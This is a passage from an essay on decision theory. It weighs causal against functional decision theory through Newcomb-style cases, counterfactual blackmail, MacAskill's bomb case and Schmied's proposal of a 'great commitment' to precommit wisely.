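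Sjölander's June 2026 paper on causal modelling uses a test that imposes one decision theory on a whole population, which is relevant to whether a disposition is worth having. Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory on this test if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their results only through their acts. Sjölander doesn't discuss binding in the paper or take a side on functional decision theory.

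A seller who can tell which theory her buyers follow violates that condition, so a population of causal buyers could lose money to her. A causal theorist can accept this because it concerns which theory to spread through a population, not what an individual buyer should do when the boxes are already full or empty.

How convincing it is to separate a good disposition from a rational act depends on what the act costs once the prediction is made:

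| Case | Policy worth being bound to | Cost of following it after the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | $1,000, whatever the opaque box holds |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take one box | $1,000 |
| Parfit's desert case, after reaching the city | Pay the driver | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail, virus deployed | Refuse to pay | At least $50 million |
| Adversarial offer | Decline | Misses a $2 gain if the box is full, saves $1 if it is empty |

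In every case except the adversarial offer, an agent who follows the policy is certain to end up with less money than if they had abandoned it at that point. Even someone who admires the disposition can see why a causal theorist calls the act a mistake. A buyer who declines the adversarial offer faces no certain loss. A causal theorist who calls declining a mistake must also claim that the buyer should ignore what his own choice would tell him about the boxes, and that claim was already in dispute.

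Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general objection to judging policies separately from acts. They say everyone would be glad to hear that their daughter followed functional decision theory, because she would get more of what she wants. They think it would be odd if loving parents hid the correct theory of rationality from their children. Schwarz would dispute that functional agents generally do better, but he could also reply that a parent is in the position of an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. A parent might also hope that a child will be too proud to give in to blackmail, without thinking that pride makes it rational to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

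Part of the disagreement is about what decision theory is for. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* says that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One commenter calls this tendentious and says it wins the argument by definition. The commenter has a point, since functional theorists also claim to be saying which decisions are wise. But they can't establish their claim just by showing that a disposition is useful.

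### A theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Elias Schmied suggests that the two sides could agree on what to do if functional theorists stopped presenting their view as a theory of rational choice. LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on functional and updateless decision theory appeared. Schmied proposes that everyone make a "great commitment", as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Which choices are rational would remain a question for decision theory, and commitment theory would cover "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

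Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case by Will MacAskill, in which the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking Right will cover the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. Left contains a live bomb, which the person can see. A long-dead predictor put it there only because he expected the person to choose Right on seeing it. Such predictions of his are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory nevertheless recommends taking Left and burning to death, because people with that policy almost always find Left empty and avoid the cleaning.

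MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to functional decision theory. A commitment theorist can say that taking Left is irrational at that moment, but that the person is keeping a commitment that was a good bet when he made it. Schmied thinks people can make such commitments, much as someone who resolves to get up early may then do so without wanting to. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep one if it meant dying.

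The great commitment would work like an early contract that covers every seller, including those the buyer has never heard of. If he made it years ago and it holds, he declines on Tuesday, and a causal theorist can approve of his having made it. It would also be free if a resolution alone can bind him. Kavka's toxin puzzle gives some reason to doubt that it can, since the buyer can foresee having a reason to break the resolution.

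Schmied calls the commitment "tautologically" good, but a causal agent would disagree, because it should want to be committed only where it thinks the commitment can still do some good. Like the program that rewrites itself on Saturday, it would exclude from the commitment any seller who had already studied it. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough to tell a person who would make the great commitment from one who already follows functional decision theory. But the adversarial seller doesn't need to model anyone that closely. She can profit if her predictions of which of two boxes a buyer will pick are slightly better than chance.

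Schmied doesn't fully accept the proposal either. He expects it to fail in the end because he thinks nobody can settle these cases without metaphysics, and he offers it mainly to make functional theorists' advice easier to accept. Wei Dai, in the comments, objects to giving up the word "rational" for that purpose. Until someone has ruled out a better account of rationality, on which people should do what is rational at all times, he doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational.

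The proposal also does little to help a buyer who reaches Tuesday without having committed. A functional theorist tells him to decline anyway. A commitment theorist can urge him to commit now, but if he is still a causal agent, he has no reason to extend the commitment to boxes the seller has already filled.
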